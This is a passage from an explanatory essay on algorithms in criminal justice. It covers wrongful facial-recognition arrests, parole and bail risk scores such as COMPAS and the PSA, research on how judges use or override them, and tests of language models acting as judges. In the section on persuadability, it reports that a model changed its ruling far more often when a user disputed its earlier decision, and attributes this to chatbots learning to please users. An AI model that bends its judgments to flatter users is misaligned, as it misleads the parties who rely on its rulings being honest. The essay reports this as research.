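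In 2018 someone stole watches from a shop in Detroit. A face recognition search using a frame from the security video returned an old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams. The report warned that the match was only a lead. Detectives put the photograph in a line-up and showed the line-up to a security contractor, who had watched the video but had not seen the theft itself. She picked Williams. In January 2020 officers arrested him outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours.

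The second of the police's two pieces of evidence depended on the first. The software had searched millions of faces for one that resembled the thief, and the contractor then had to say which of six men resembled the thief, so she was likely to pick Williams whether or not he was guilty. An independent check would have used something other than his face, such as where his phone had been that day.

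Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024 for $300,000 and changed its rules. Its officers may no longer arrest someone based solely on a facial recognition result or on a line-up that directly follows one. They need independent evidence that links the suspect to the crime. The line-up restriction is the important change, because most departments already had some form of rule against arrests based on facial recognition alone, and officers could easily get around it by holding a line-up. The city also agreed to review earlier cases in which facial recognition had led to a warrant.

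The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that at least eight Americans had been wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition match. It also found that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people identified by the software, with no independent evidence against them. The true number of wrongful arrests is certainly higher than eight, because police often don't tell defendants that they used the software. An error rate can't be calculated from this count without the number of correct arrests.

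New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025, after a woman said that a delivery man had exposed himself to her. Facial recognition software had suggested Williams, and the woman then picked his photograph from a line-up. She had described a man of about five feet six and 160 pounds, but Williams is six feet two and weighed 230 pounds. He spent more than two days in jail before phone records helped show that he had been miles away. A detective could have caught the mistake without understanding facial recognition, by comparing Williams's height with the woman's description.

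Another case became public in 2026. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, had accused Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman, of bank fraud after facial recognition software pointed to her. A detective compared her photographs with the security images and agreed that she looked like the culprit. She spent more than five months in jail until her lawyer produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time. As in the Mayfield case, a person had confirmed the software's match by relying on the same resemblance that had produced it.

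Testing can expose faults that individual cases would never reveal. In Britain, the National Physical Laboratory tested the software that police use to search their national database of arrest photographs. At one setting, the false match rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people. The Guardian and Liberty Investigates reported in December 2025 that police leaders had earlier raised the threshold for a match, which greatly reduced this bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting too few investigative leads, and police leaders lowered the threshold the month after raising it.

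## Risk scores given to judges, 1928 to 2026

Parole boards were using statistical scores decades before police forces searched photographs by computer. Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, studied the files of 3,000 men who had left Illinois prisons on parole. In 1928 he published a table based on 21 facts, such as a man's work record and previous offences. A man got one point for each fact that was associated with success on parole. Only 1.5% of men with 16 or more points broke the terms of their parole, compared with 76% of those with four or fewer. From 1933 Illinois employed sociologists to calculate such scores for its parole board.

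The table looks more accurate than it was, because Burgess tested it on the same men whose files he had used to build it. It was also less objective than it looks, because one of the facts it used was a man's "social type", and somebody had to decide whether he was a "farm boy" or a "ne'er-do-well".

### Formulas and broken legs

The psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared predictions based on an expert's judgement (clinical) with those from a formula that combines recorded facts (statistical). He found about twenty studies in which both methods had predicted the same thing, such as success in training or a return to prison. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the experts. Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such studies in 2000 and found only eight in which the experts were clearly better.

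Meehl also described when an expert should ignore the formula. If a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight because he goes almost every week, anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should predict that he won't. But Meehl and two colleagues wrote in 1989 that experts who are free to depart from a formula see too many exceptions.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi use $U$ for facts missing from the data and $\varepsilon$ for noise. The broken leg belongs to $U$, and a judge's fatigue belongs to $\varepsilon$. A judge who overrides a score may have noticed a fact like the broken leg or may just be tired, and court records rarely show which.

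Dyevre and Shahvaroughi use this framework to separate three questions: how well the score predicts, whether it predicts better than the judge, and how seeing it affects her decisions. A score can predict fairly well but still less accurately than judges do. Even a score that predicts better than judges won't change their decisions if they ignore it.

### COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment

Most of the American debate has been about two instruments. COMPAS, a commercial product of Northpointe (now Equivant), dates from 1998. It draws on a 137-item questionnaire and gives defendants scores from 1 to 10. The company discloses little about how it calculates them. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, attempts to reconstruct the calculation suggest it is close to a weighted sum, which would make it little more sophisticated than the computer judge D'Amato imagined in 1977.

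The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is simpler, and its formula is public. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy, paid for its development, and dozens of American jurisdictions give its results to judges who set bail. It uses the defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history. It produces a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of new violent crime.

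Suppose the 24-year-old accused of burglary, who once missed a court date and has no address on file, has no convictions and no other charge pending. If he missed the court date within the past two years, he gets two points, which puts him at 3 on the scale for missing court. If he missed it earlier, he gets one point and a score of 2. The missing address doesn't count. His age adds nothing, but at 22 it would have added two points towards his score for new crime.

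Each jurisdiction has its own formula for turning the scores into a recommendation, such as release or cash bail, so the same scores could lead to different recommendations in different counties.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with later arrests in Broward County, Florida. Among people who had no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of black defendants but only 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups, which is compatible with ProPublica's finding.

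Suppose that 50 of 100 people in group A will reoffend, and 20 of 100 in group B. The tool labels 50 people in group A "high risk", of whom 35 reoffend, and 10 people in group B, of whom 7 reoffend. The label is therefore right 70% of the time in both groups. But the tool also gives the label to 15 of the 50 people in group A who would not reoffend (30%), compared with only 3 of the 80 in group B (less than 4%).

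If the two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score can't give the label the same meaning in both groups and also have the same false positive and false negative rates for each. Both instruments leave race out of the formula, but that doesn't solve the problem. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that age, which the scores use, is correlated with race in American criminal data.

### How well the scores predict

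The share of correct predictions can be a misleading measure of a risk tool. If 5% of defendants commit a violent crime while awaiting trial, a tool that never predicts one is useless even though it is right 95% of the time.

Researchers therefore mostly report the AUC (area under the curve), the measure Phillips and colleagues used for face examiners. It is the chance that the score ranks a defendant who reoffended above one who didn't, so 0.5 is again no better than guessing. The AUC doesn't depend on the cutoff between low and high risk.

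The systematic reviews that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss found the following:

| Scores reviewed | AUC |
|---|---|
| Six pretrial instruments, including COMPAS and the PSA | 0.64 to 0.73 |
| Nine sentencing instruments, all studies | 0.42 to 0.82 |
| The same, only studies of more than 500 people | 0.57 to 0.75 |

At 0.70, the score ranks the wrong person higher in three of every ten such pairs. That is much better than chance, but less accurate than most people would imagine when they hear that an algorithm has rated a man "high risk". Untrained students did about as well on the very difficult faces in Phillips and colleagues' study. A result of 0.42 means that ranking people in reverse order would have worked better, though in a small study this may be due to chance.

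A good AUC also doesn't show that the probabilities are right. A score that doubles everyone's true risk still ranks people in the correct order, so its AUC doesn't change, but a judge who reads "40%" when the true risk is 20% may jail someone as a result. Very few studies check whether the probabilities are right.

Better software might not help much. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one advanced machine-learning system in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board, and mixed evidence on whether such methods predict crime better than older formulas. The usual inputs are a handful of facts about age and criminal record, so there are few complicated patterns to find. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) tried to build a better score for Virginia, but theirs still explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended. Both their score and the official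 one could sort people into lower and higher risk, but neither could predict much about any one person.

### Whether a score beats the judge

Laboratory studies have had mixed results. Dressel and Farid (2018) asked 400 people online to read short descriptions of defendants and predict who would reoffend. Participants were right about two-thirds of the time, roughly as often as COMPAS. But they learned after each answer whether it was correct, which no judge does, and people did considerably worse in later studies without this feedback. The descriptions also contained only relevant facts, so participants had little to distract them.

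The best-known comparison with real judges, by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), used bail cases from New York City. The main obstacle was that nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers got around much of this problem because judges received cases more or less at random and some judges were far more lenient than others.

A lenient judge might release 900 of 1,000 defendants, and a strict judge 800 of another 1,000. Since the cases were assigned by chance, the two groups of 1,000 should be alike. The researchers start with the 900 people the lenient judge released, whose behaviour after release is on record. The algorithm picks the 100 riskiest, and the researchers count them as jailed too. They then compare the remaining 800 with the 800 the strict judge released, with no outcomes missing from either group. If the algorithm's 800 miss fewer court dates,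 it has chosen better than the strict judge.

This works only for making a lenient judge stricter. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, Kleinberg and colleagues had to try different assumptions. In their simulations, the algorithm could cut crime (here mostly failing to appear in court) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

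The strict judges jailed extra defendants from all levels of risk, not just the next riskiest. Judges in general gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release risky people accused of something minor and to jail safe people accused of something serious. Even a model that only imitated the judges' decisions did better than the judges. It had the recorded facts but lacked both the judges' extra information and their day-to-day inconsistency, which suggests that the inconsistency harmed their decisions more than the extra information helped.

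The strongest objection is that researchers may have mistaken decisions for errors when judges were pursuing other aims. Kleinberg and colleagues reduced this problem by studying bail, where the law let judges consider only the risks of flight and rearrest. But Stevenson and Doleac suspect that judges dislike jailing teenagers whatever the law says. Youth is among the best predictors of crime, so a judge with this aversion may knowingly release a high-risk nineteen-year-old.

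Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the New York data with weaker assumptions about what judges want, and still estimated that at least 20% of them make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing judges with an algorithm only in the cases where they make such mistakes was an improvement, but replacing them in every case was better or worse depending on how one weighed release against crime.

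Kleinberg and colleagues built their algorithm for research, however, and no judge in the study saw it. Judges do see the PSA. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found that following it automatically in Wisconsin would have produced more errors than the judges made, mainly by imposing cash bail on people who would have behaved well without it. Some scores can evidently beat judges, but a court can't assume that the one it uses does.

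### What changes when judges see a score

Kentucky passed a law in 2011 that required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail and favoured release for people with low or moderate scores. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) compared bail decisions before and after the law. Judges set bail quite differently at first, but the share of defendants who were released rose only slightly, and judges gradually returned to their old habits over the next few years. Missed court dates and crime before trial also rose a little.

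Race was harder to analyse because practice differed so much between regions. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) quotes Stevenson's finding that, before the law took effect, rural defendants were about eight percentage points more likely to be in jail before trial than defendants in cities and suburbs. Once she allowed for regional trends, she found that the scores had no effect on the racial gap.

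Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the same reform to separate the effect of recommendations from that of risk predictions, which usually come together. Kentucky's judges already received risk predictions. The reform left these unchanged but added an explicit recommendation in some cases. For borderline defendants, a recommendation to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40%. If judges had previously been lenient to 30 of 100 such people, they would now be lenient to about 40.

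The judges had learned nothing new about these defendants. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes how much blame a judge risks. If she releases someone on her own judgement and he commits a robbery, the newspapers will blame her, but if the official tool recommended release, she can share the blame. A score alone is already a kind of recommendation, but adding the word "release" makes it considerably stronger.

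Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, also found that judges facing re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large American courts and likewise described them as using the scores strategically, under competing institutional pressures.

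### Virginia's sentencing scores

In the early 2000s Virginia added a risk score to its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent felonies. People with low scores got a recommendation for an alternative to prison or jail, which the state calls diversion, but judges kept the final decision.

To find out whether the score influenced judges, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just on either side of the cut-off for a diversion recommendation, who were probably very similar apart from a one-point difference in score. Those who just qualified were six percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The score therefore affected sentencing, although judges diverted fewer than half of the defendants recommended for diversion.

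Overall, the score failed to do what the state wanted. Sentences got shorter for people with low scores and longer for people with high ones, but total imprisonment for nonviolent offenders stayed the same. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if the score had helped judges lock up the right people. Judges also relied on the score less over time.

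Age is part of the explanation. Young defendants had high scores because young people reoffend more, but judges traditionally treat youth as a reason for mercy. Relative to older defendants, the score raised young defendants' chance of imprisonment by 4 percentage points and lengthened their sentences by 12%. In a simulation in which judges followed every recommendation, the increases were 15 points and 53%.

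Many of these overrides were therefore mistakes in predicting crime, though they may have been fair as punishment. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report that strictly following the score would have meant less imprisonment overall but longer sentences for young defendants.

In the courts where the score had the most influence, the gap between black and white defendants widened, partly because judges were more likely to override a high score and be lenient to a white defendant than to a black defendant with the same score.

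Virginia's risk score for sex offenders could only justify longer sentences under the state's guidelines, but it had the unintended effect of lowering sentences on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political protection. They call this the Willie Horton hypothesis, after a prisoner whose crimes while on release featured in attack advertisements in the 1988 presidential campaign.

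### Two randomised trials

All these studies depend on finding good comparisons in ordinary court records. A team at Harvard and other universities instead persuaded courts to decide at random whether the judge in each case received the PSA.

Random assignment also solves part of the problem of unseen outcomes. Suppose 1,000 defendants go before judges who don't see the score and 1,000 go before judges who do. Without the score, judges release 700 people without cash bail, of whom 150 get into trouble and 550 behave. With it, they release 720, of whom 140 get into trouble and 580 behave.

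Because people were assigned to the two groups at random, both should contain about the same number who would get into trouble if released. If judges release 10 fewer of these people when they have the score, they must give cash bail to 10 more of them. By the same reasoning, they give cash bail to 30 fewer people who would have stayed out of trouble. The score therefore reduces errors by 40, and researchers can calculate this without knowing what each person given bail would have done if released.

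The first trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests from it and found little or no difference in the number of errors judges made with and without the PSA. They describe the data as interim and the analysis as an illustration of their method, so the final figures may differ.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, with 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. The judge never met the defendant. She based her decision on the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, any criminal record she chose to look up and, in half the cases, the PSA.

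Both papers print enough figures to compare how often judges agreed with the PSA when they could see it and when they couldn't.

| | Wisconsin | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement when judges did not see the recommendation | 70% | 42% |
| Agreement when judges saw it | 76% | 48% |
| Which was usually harsher when they disagreed | The PSA | The judge |

In both states, showing the PSA to the judge raised agreement by only about six percentage points.

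Utah is a more surprising case than Wisconsin, because judges there disagreed with the score more often than not even though they held no hearing and so had few facts that it lacked. When the PSA recommended release without cash bail, judges granted it in 20% of cases without seeing the recommendation and in 28% after seeing it. They can't have found an unusual fact that the score missed in nearly three-quarters of these files. More likely, they had a different view of how much risk justifies cash bail, and seeing the county's formula didn't change it.

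Imai and colleagues give another reason why a risk score might not help. It estimates what will happen if the judge releases someone without bail, but not whether bail would make any difference. Some defendants would commit no crime either way, and some would reoffend either way. Bail prevents a crime by a third group and leads to one by a fourth, for example because a man in jail loses his job. A judge who knows only that a defendant is "high risk" can't tell whether bail would help. How good the decisions look, with or without the PSA, therefore depends on how much weight one gives to a crime, a needless bail order and the burden of bail itself.

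### When an override helps

Suppose a score gives yes-or-no answers in 1,000 cases and 700 of them are right. The judge overrides 200 of the 1,000. With only two possible answers, overriding a wrong answer makes it right, and overriding a right answer makes it wrong. If $k$ of her 200 overrides are correct, the number of right answers becomes

$$700 - (200 - k) + k = 500 + 2k$$

The total is more than 700 only if $k$ is greater than 100, which means more than half of her 200 overrides must be correct. This is hard because the score is wrong in only 30% of cases. If she overrides at random, about 60 overrides will be correct and the total will fall to about 620. If 150 are correct because she is good at spotting "broken legs", decisive facts that the score leaves out, the total will rise to 800.

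In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail decisions in an American city from October 2016. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The study covered 62 judges, so this group is about six people, and we should be careful about drawing conclusions from what they had in common. But they were less likely to release people facing violent charges or with aggravating circumstances in their files, which suggests they responded to the right things.

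The half-and-half rule assumes that both errors are equally bad. Suppose a judge thinks that releasing one person who commits a crime is as bad as jailing three who wouldn't. By her own standard, she is right to override recommendations to release if more than one in four of the people she jails this way would have offended. A researcher who weighs both errors equally will conclude that she predicts badly, although she may just be stricter.

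A judge who uses a score can also do better than she would alone and still do worse than the score alone. If she would have got 600 cases right by herself, the 620 from random overrides would be an improvement, but still fewer than the score would have got right without her. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments across many fields, found that on average people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to make a decision. Combinations tended to do better than either alone when the person was better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

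Evidence from courts fits this only partly. Most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied predicted worse than the algorithm, and their overrides reduced accuracy. In Wisconsin, though, judges alone did better than the PSA. Based on the meta-analysis, combining the two should have improved accuracy, but Ben-Michael and colleagues found no gain. The simplest explanation is that the judges changed too few decisions for a gain to appear. Judges who make little use of advice are also unlikely to show much automation bias.

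### State v. Loomis

In 2013 police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis in a car used in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to fleeing from an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not check a secret formula, that it based his score on what other people had done, and that it took his sex into account.

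Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled against the defendant in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It held that judges may consider a COMPAS score, but may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing a score must include a warning about its limits, including the secrecy of the formula and doubts about how it treats minorities. The court was satisfied that the score hadn't decided Loomis's sentence, partly because the trial judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without it.

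Override data suggest that judges in general have little trouble obeying this rule. Virginia's judges refused most of the recommended diversions, and Utah's rejected the PSA's advice in about half of all cases. If scores generally determined decisions, judges would agree with them far more often, and seeing the score would raise agreement by much more than six points.

But the rule protects individuals, and for them the data are less reassuring. Virginia's comparison at the cut-off implies that for about six in every hundred people near it, a difference of about one point in the score determined whether they were locked up, even though judges were free to ignore the score and often did. Nobody can identify those people. A judge could honestly give each of them other reasons for the sentence, such as a long record or a serious offence, because the same reasons could have applied to the people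 she diverted.

Judges may not know how much a risk score affected their own sentencing decisions. In another Wisconsin case, Paul Zilly had agreed with the prosecutor on a year in county jail for stealing a lawnmower and some tools. The judge saw his COMPAS scores, rejected the agreement and gave him two years in state prison. After one of the creators of COMPAS testified that he had not designed it for sentencing, the judge cut the term to 18 months and said he would probably have given that sentence without the scores.

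A judge could make a better record by writing down the sentence she has in mind before opening the score, then noting any change and her reason for it, though *Loomis* does not require this.

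## Language models tested as judges, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 John Roberts, the Chief Justice of the United States, predicted that human judges would "be around for a while". Risk scores were unlikely to replace them because they cover only one part of a decision. A language model can read both sides' briefs, pick a winner and write the judgment, so researchers have started to test what happens when it decides alone. Competent lawyers disagree about the right answer in hard cases, so most tests compare models with judges, examiners or ordinary people, or change a detail that shouldn't matter and check whether the result changes.

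### A war-crimes appeal

The best-known test reused an experiment on real judges. Spamann and Kloehn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international war-crimes tribunal. They varied whether the lower court's decision agreed with a precedent or went against it, and whether the file described the defendant sympathetically or unsympathetically, which is legally irrelevant. Each judge saw one of the four combinations.

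The precedent had no detectable effect on whether judges upheld the conviction, though law professors had expected it to matter more. The share of judges who upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants, but the judges' written reasons didn't mention what kind of man the defendant was.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the case to GPT-4o, a 2024 model that OpenAI has since replaced, and compared its decisions with those of 31 of these judges. The precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and the defendant's character did not. Law students had decided the case the same way, but the judges had done the opposite. Posner and Saran then tried to make the model act more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by telling it to consider sympathy, but it still dismissed the sympathetic facts as irrelevant.

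### A car accident and two states' laws

In 2026 Posner and Saran repeated the exercise with GPT-5, using a choice-of-law problem that Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, had given to 61 federal judges, who had 50 minutes each. In the problem, two people from the same state have a car accident in another state, and the judge must decide which state's law governs the compensation. The researchers varied the court, the places, and whether the injured person or the defendant deserved more sympathy.

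Suppose the accident happens in Kansas and both people live in Nebraska. A Wyoming court follows a fixed rule and applies the law of the place where the accident happened, which is Kansas. A South Dakota court follows a more open-ended standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which here is Nebraska, where both people live. If the accident happens in Nebraska and both people live in Kansas, the Wyoming court applies Nebraska law and the South Dakota court applies Kansas law. A decision counted as correct if it applied the law indicated by the court's own approach.

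GPT-5 was correct every time, under the rule and under the standard, and the judges were correct 52% of the time. Sympathy affected neither.

The judges probably weren't guessing, although their score was close to the 50% expected from tossing a coin to choose between the two states. In a 2021 draft, Klerman and Spamann noted that many judges awarded full compensation even when the law seemed to require a cap on damages. If the law calls for a cap in half of the cases, a judge who always awards full compensation will score 50% without being confused about anything. Some judges did make plain mistakes of fact or law, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on a lecture that Posner gave in April 2026.

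GPT-5's perfect score also means less than the same score from 61 different judges would, because running one model many times is like asking one judge the same question many times. The score shows that GPT-5 reliably solves this problem, but the model could be just as reliably wrong on another. OpenAI has since released newer models, which would need their own tests.

D'Amato wanted computer judges to start with this kind of question. But a judge that always applies the existing rule would probably have awarded nothing to the injured passenger in his Wisconsin example.

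### Whether a good judge should depart from the law

Posner and Saran point out that GPT-4o behaved like the students, whom most people would agree are not qualified to be judges, and they do not conclude that the model is the better judge. In their post *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, they suggest that experienced judges depart from rules because they can tell when a rule would lead to injustice. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote the first draft of the post from their paper and proposed that a model could be valuable where strict rules are desirable. Posner and Saran added in brackets that they doubted there were many such cases.

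This defence of the judges works better for the car accident than for the war-crimes appeal. A judge who ignores a cap on damages may be acting on a view of justice that she could explain and defend. In the appeal, judges treated two defendants very differently for the same conduct and left the difference out of their reasons, which looks more like bias than wisdom. As a partial answer, Posner thinks judges have always justified their decisions with an "official story" that differs from their real motives, and that a model learns only the official story because that is what published opinions contain. That may well be true, but a defendant can't challenge a motive on appeal if the judge never wrote it down.

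Other researchers have since found similar rigidity in Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025. When told either to follow the law or to do justice, the models largely ignored whichever aim the instruction left out. People, including judges, balanced the two. Whoever writes a model's instruction has to set that balance in advance for every case.

The result can also depend on which model a court uses. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes 158,388 answers from five AI systems to an old question in contract law, whether someone should break a contract when a better offer comes along and he can fully compensate the other side. In the basic version of the question, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract in 100% of its answers and Claude Opus 4.1 in 3.9%. Both were very consistent, so consistency doesn't show which of them is right.

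### When one side has the better advocate

In court, the two sides rarely have equally good lawyers. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how much this matters when the judge is a model. They chose 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the judges had disagreed, so a competent lawyer could defend either result. Four models of varying ability wrote 1,200 arguments as advocates. Twenty model judges, some of them the same model with different settings, then read the facts with one argument for each side and named a winner.

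Each advocate argued for either side at random. If a judge cared only about the merits of the case, each advocate would win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measure the departure from that as

$$p_2 = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the numbers of wins for two advocates who meet $n$ times. If one wins 75 of 100 cases and the other 25, $p_2$ is 50/200 = 0.25, and if they win 50 each it is zero.

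All 20 judges were persuadable. On average, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the most persuasive advocate, GPT-5.1, faced the least persuasive, GPT-4o, it won between 63% and over 90% of the time. That range was about 66% to 79% for the large commercial models a court would be most likely to consider (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, all of which now have newer versions).

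A judge should be open to good arguments, and a better advocate may win because she spots a legal point that her opponent missed. Suttle and Lillis found some evidence of this. They had two copies of the same model argue against each other and gave only one a summary of the arguments from the real case. That copy won more often in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin. But style or something else also seems to matter, because two law graduates who compared the arguments did not rate GPT-4o's as the worst, whereas the model judges in effect did. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their ratings are an unreliable standard. Nobody gave the arguments to human judges, who presumably also decide more often for the better lawyer.

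A judge's decision should not depend on which side it reads first. Suttle and Lillis took the cases in which GPT-4o had argued against GPT-5.1 and swapped the order of the parties and their arguments. The winner changed in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on which model was judging.

Some of these changes are ordinary variation between runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, on its lower setting, changed its decision in 11% of the swapped trials. But it also departed from its usual answer 11% of the time when it decided the same cases without any arguments, so two identical runs would disagree at least that often. Claude Sonnet 4.5, on its higher setting, departed from its usual answer 3% of the time without arguments but changed its decision in 18% of the swapped trials, so the order of the arguments probably did affect its decisions.

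The worst judge in this test, a small version of GPT-5 with little reasoning, changed its decision 58% of the time. It had also seemed the least persuadable of the 20 judges. Each advocate won about half the time, apparently because the model failed to tell good arguments from bad ones rather than because it was applying a consistent view of the law.

Suttle and Lillis also gave each judge a one-sided argument against the decision it would otherwise reach. Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its higher setting changed its decision in 11% of these trials. When the prompt also included its earlier decision, so that the argument looked like a user disagreeing with it, the rate rose to 55%. Chatbots learn to please their users, and a litigant who can dispute such a judge's decision has a good chance of changing it.

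### Victims and famous companies

Sympathy for the parties did not influence GPT-4o or GPT-5, but other irrelevant facts may influence a model. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested five models from 2025, including GPT-5 in two settings. In one story, a student, Lucia, lends her iPad to a classmate, and in another version the classmate breaks it. Lucia acts the same way in both, but the models rated her character 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale when she was a victim. The difference for people had been 0.5 points.

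In a discrimination case, the models awarded employees between 1.6 and 3 times as much when the employer was a prestigious company, while people awarded 3 times as much. Some of this difference may not be bias, since a court may have good reason to make a rich company pay more. In another case, an expert witness's affiliation with Yale rather than Ohio State had little effect on the models. In earlier studies, the prestige of an expert's credentials had a larger effect on human jurors.

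Liu did this study at a high school, with about ten runs per question, so some of the differences could easily be due to chance. The spread within a single model is more worrying than the averages. Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million. GPT-5 gave the same answer to the choice-of-law problem every time, but it is much easier to be consistent when choosing between two states than when choosing an amount of money.

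### What counts as reasonable

"Reasonable" is one of the most common open-textured words in law. Arbel (2025), in *The Silicon Reasonable Person*, asked whether models can predict how ordinary people apply it, and Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, tested this with questions that have numerical answers. They put 25 questions, such as how many weeks a construction project may reasonably run late, to 500 people and to 26 models released no later than 2025. Half of the people gave the reasonable amount and half gave the ideal amount. Each model gave the reasonable amount 20 times, without an explanation.

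On some questions, such as the construction delay, the models' answers were statistically indistinguishable from people's. On others they differed a lot:

| Question | Typical answer from people | Typical answer from models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
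| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety | 15% | 5% |
| Ban on working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |

Patel and colleagues write that no typical answer from the models was wildly different from people's, which is hard to reconcile with the ninefold gap on immigrant detention. They also say that the answers are unlikely to exist in the models' training text. But American immigration law sets a 90-day period for removing someone after a final order, and the models may have repeated that figure. Almost every model answered that a landlord should give 24 hours' notice before entering a flat, which is also the figure in several states' statutes. Patel and colleagues themselves observe that the models turned a flexible standard into a rule.

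The answers in the table mostly favour governments and companies, although the researchers didn't design the questions to test for that. Across all 25 questions, the models' answers were also very slightly closer to those of older, white, male and better-educated people. For example, on a measure where 1 means an identical pattern of answers, the models scored 0.706 with people who had a bachelor's degree and 0.687 with people who didn't.

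A related proposal is to ask a model what a disputed word in a contract or statute ordinarily means. In *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein object that small changes in the question can change the answer, and that nobody has shown that the answers measure ordinary meaning. A model learns from billions of sentences, but far more of them come from some people than from others, and its makers also train it to give answers that users like. Its answer would therefore give a court at best indirect evidence of whether ordinary people call an electric scooter a "vehicle". Patel and colleagues' comparison supports the objection, because without the survey of 500 people nobody could have known which of the models' answers to trust.

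### An examination for adjudicators

Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, gave three models the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The exam tests two different skills. Candidates answer 50 multiple-choice questions, then have two hours to write a judgment. The models took it after the human candidates had finished, under the same time limits, with software that searched Polish statutes and past decisions. The official examiners marked the results.

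GPT-4.1 got 74% of the questions right, and Bielik, a much smaller Polish model, got 70%. Claude 4 Sonnet ran out of time after 30 questions and finished with 40%. The examiners were unimpressed because they thought a person with all the statutes at hand would have got everything right.

None of the models passed the written part. They cited the wrong provisions, invented facts or sources, and argued poorly. Karp and colleagues also had GPT-4o mark the judgments using the official criteria, and its marks often differed from the examiners'. A court that used one model to check another's judgments would therefore have little protection against these mistakes.

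GPT-4.1 did much better at formal checks, such as whether an appellant had paid the fee. In tests on 101 earlier cases, its average accuracy on the yes-or-no checks was 98.6%. That figure needs some caution because only about 4% of the appeals were late, so a program that marked every appeal as on time would be right about 96% of the time on that check.

All three models are now out of date, and newer ones might pass. But the gap between the two parts of the exam is probably not specific to Poland. Karp and colleagues cite an earlier test on the Brazilian bar exam in which models also passed the multiple-choice part and did badly at drafting.

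### An AI arbitrator

A machine could replace a judge soonest in private arbitration, because the parties can agree to it in advance and courts rarely reopen the result. The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers commercial disputes, introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025. It handles only construction disputes decided on documents, without a hearing, and both sides must agree to use it. The association developed it with McKinsey's AI division and trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards.

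A subcontractor who says that a builder owes him for extra work would go through these steps:

1. He and the builder upload their claims, contracts, invoices and other evidence.
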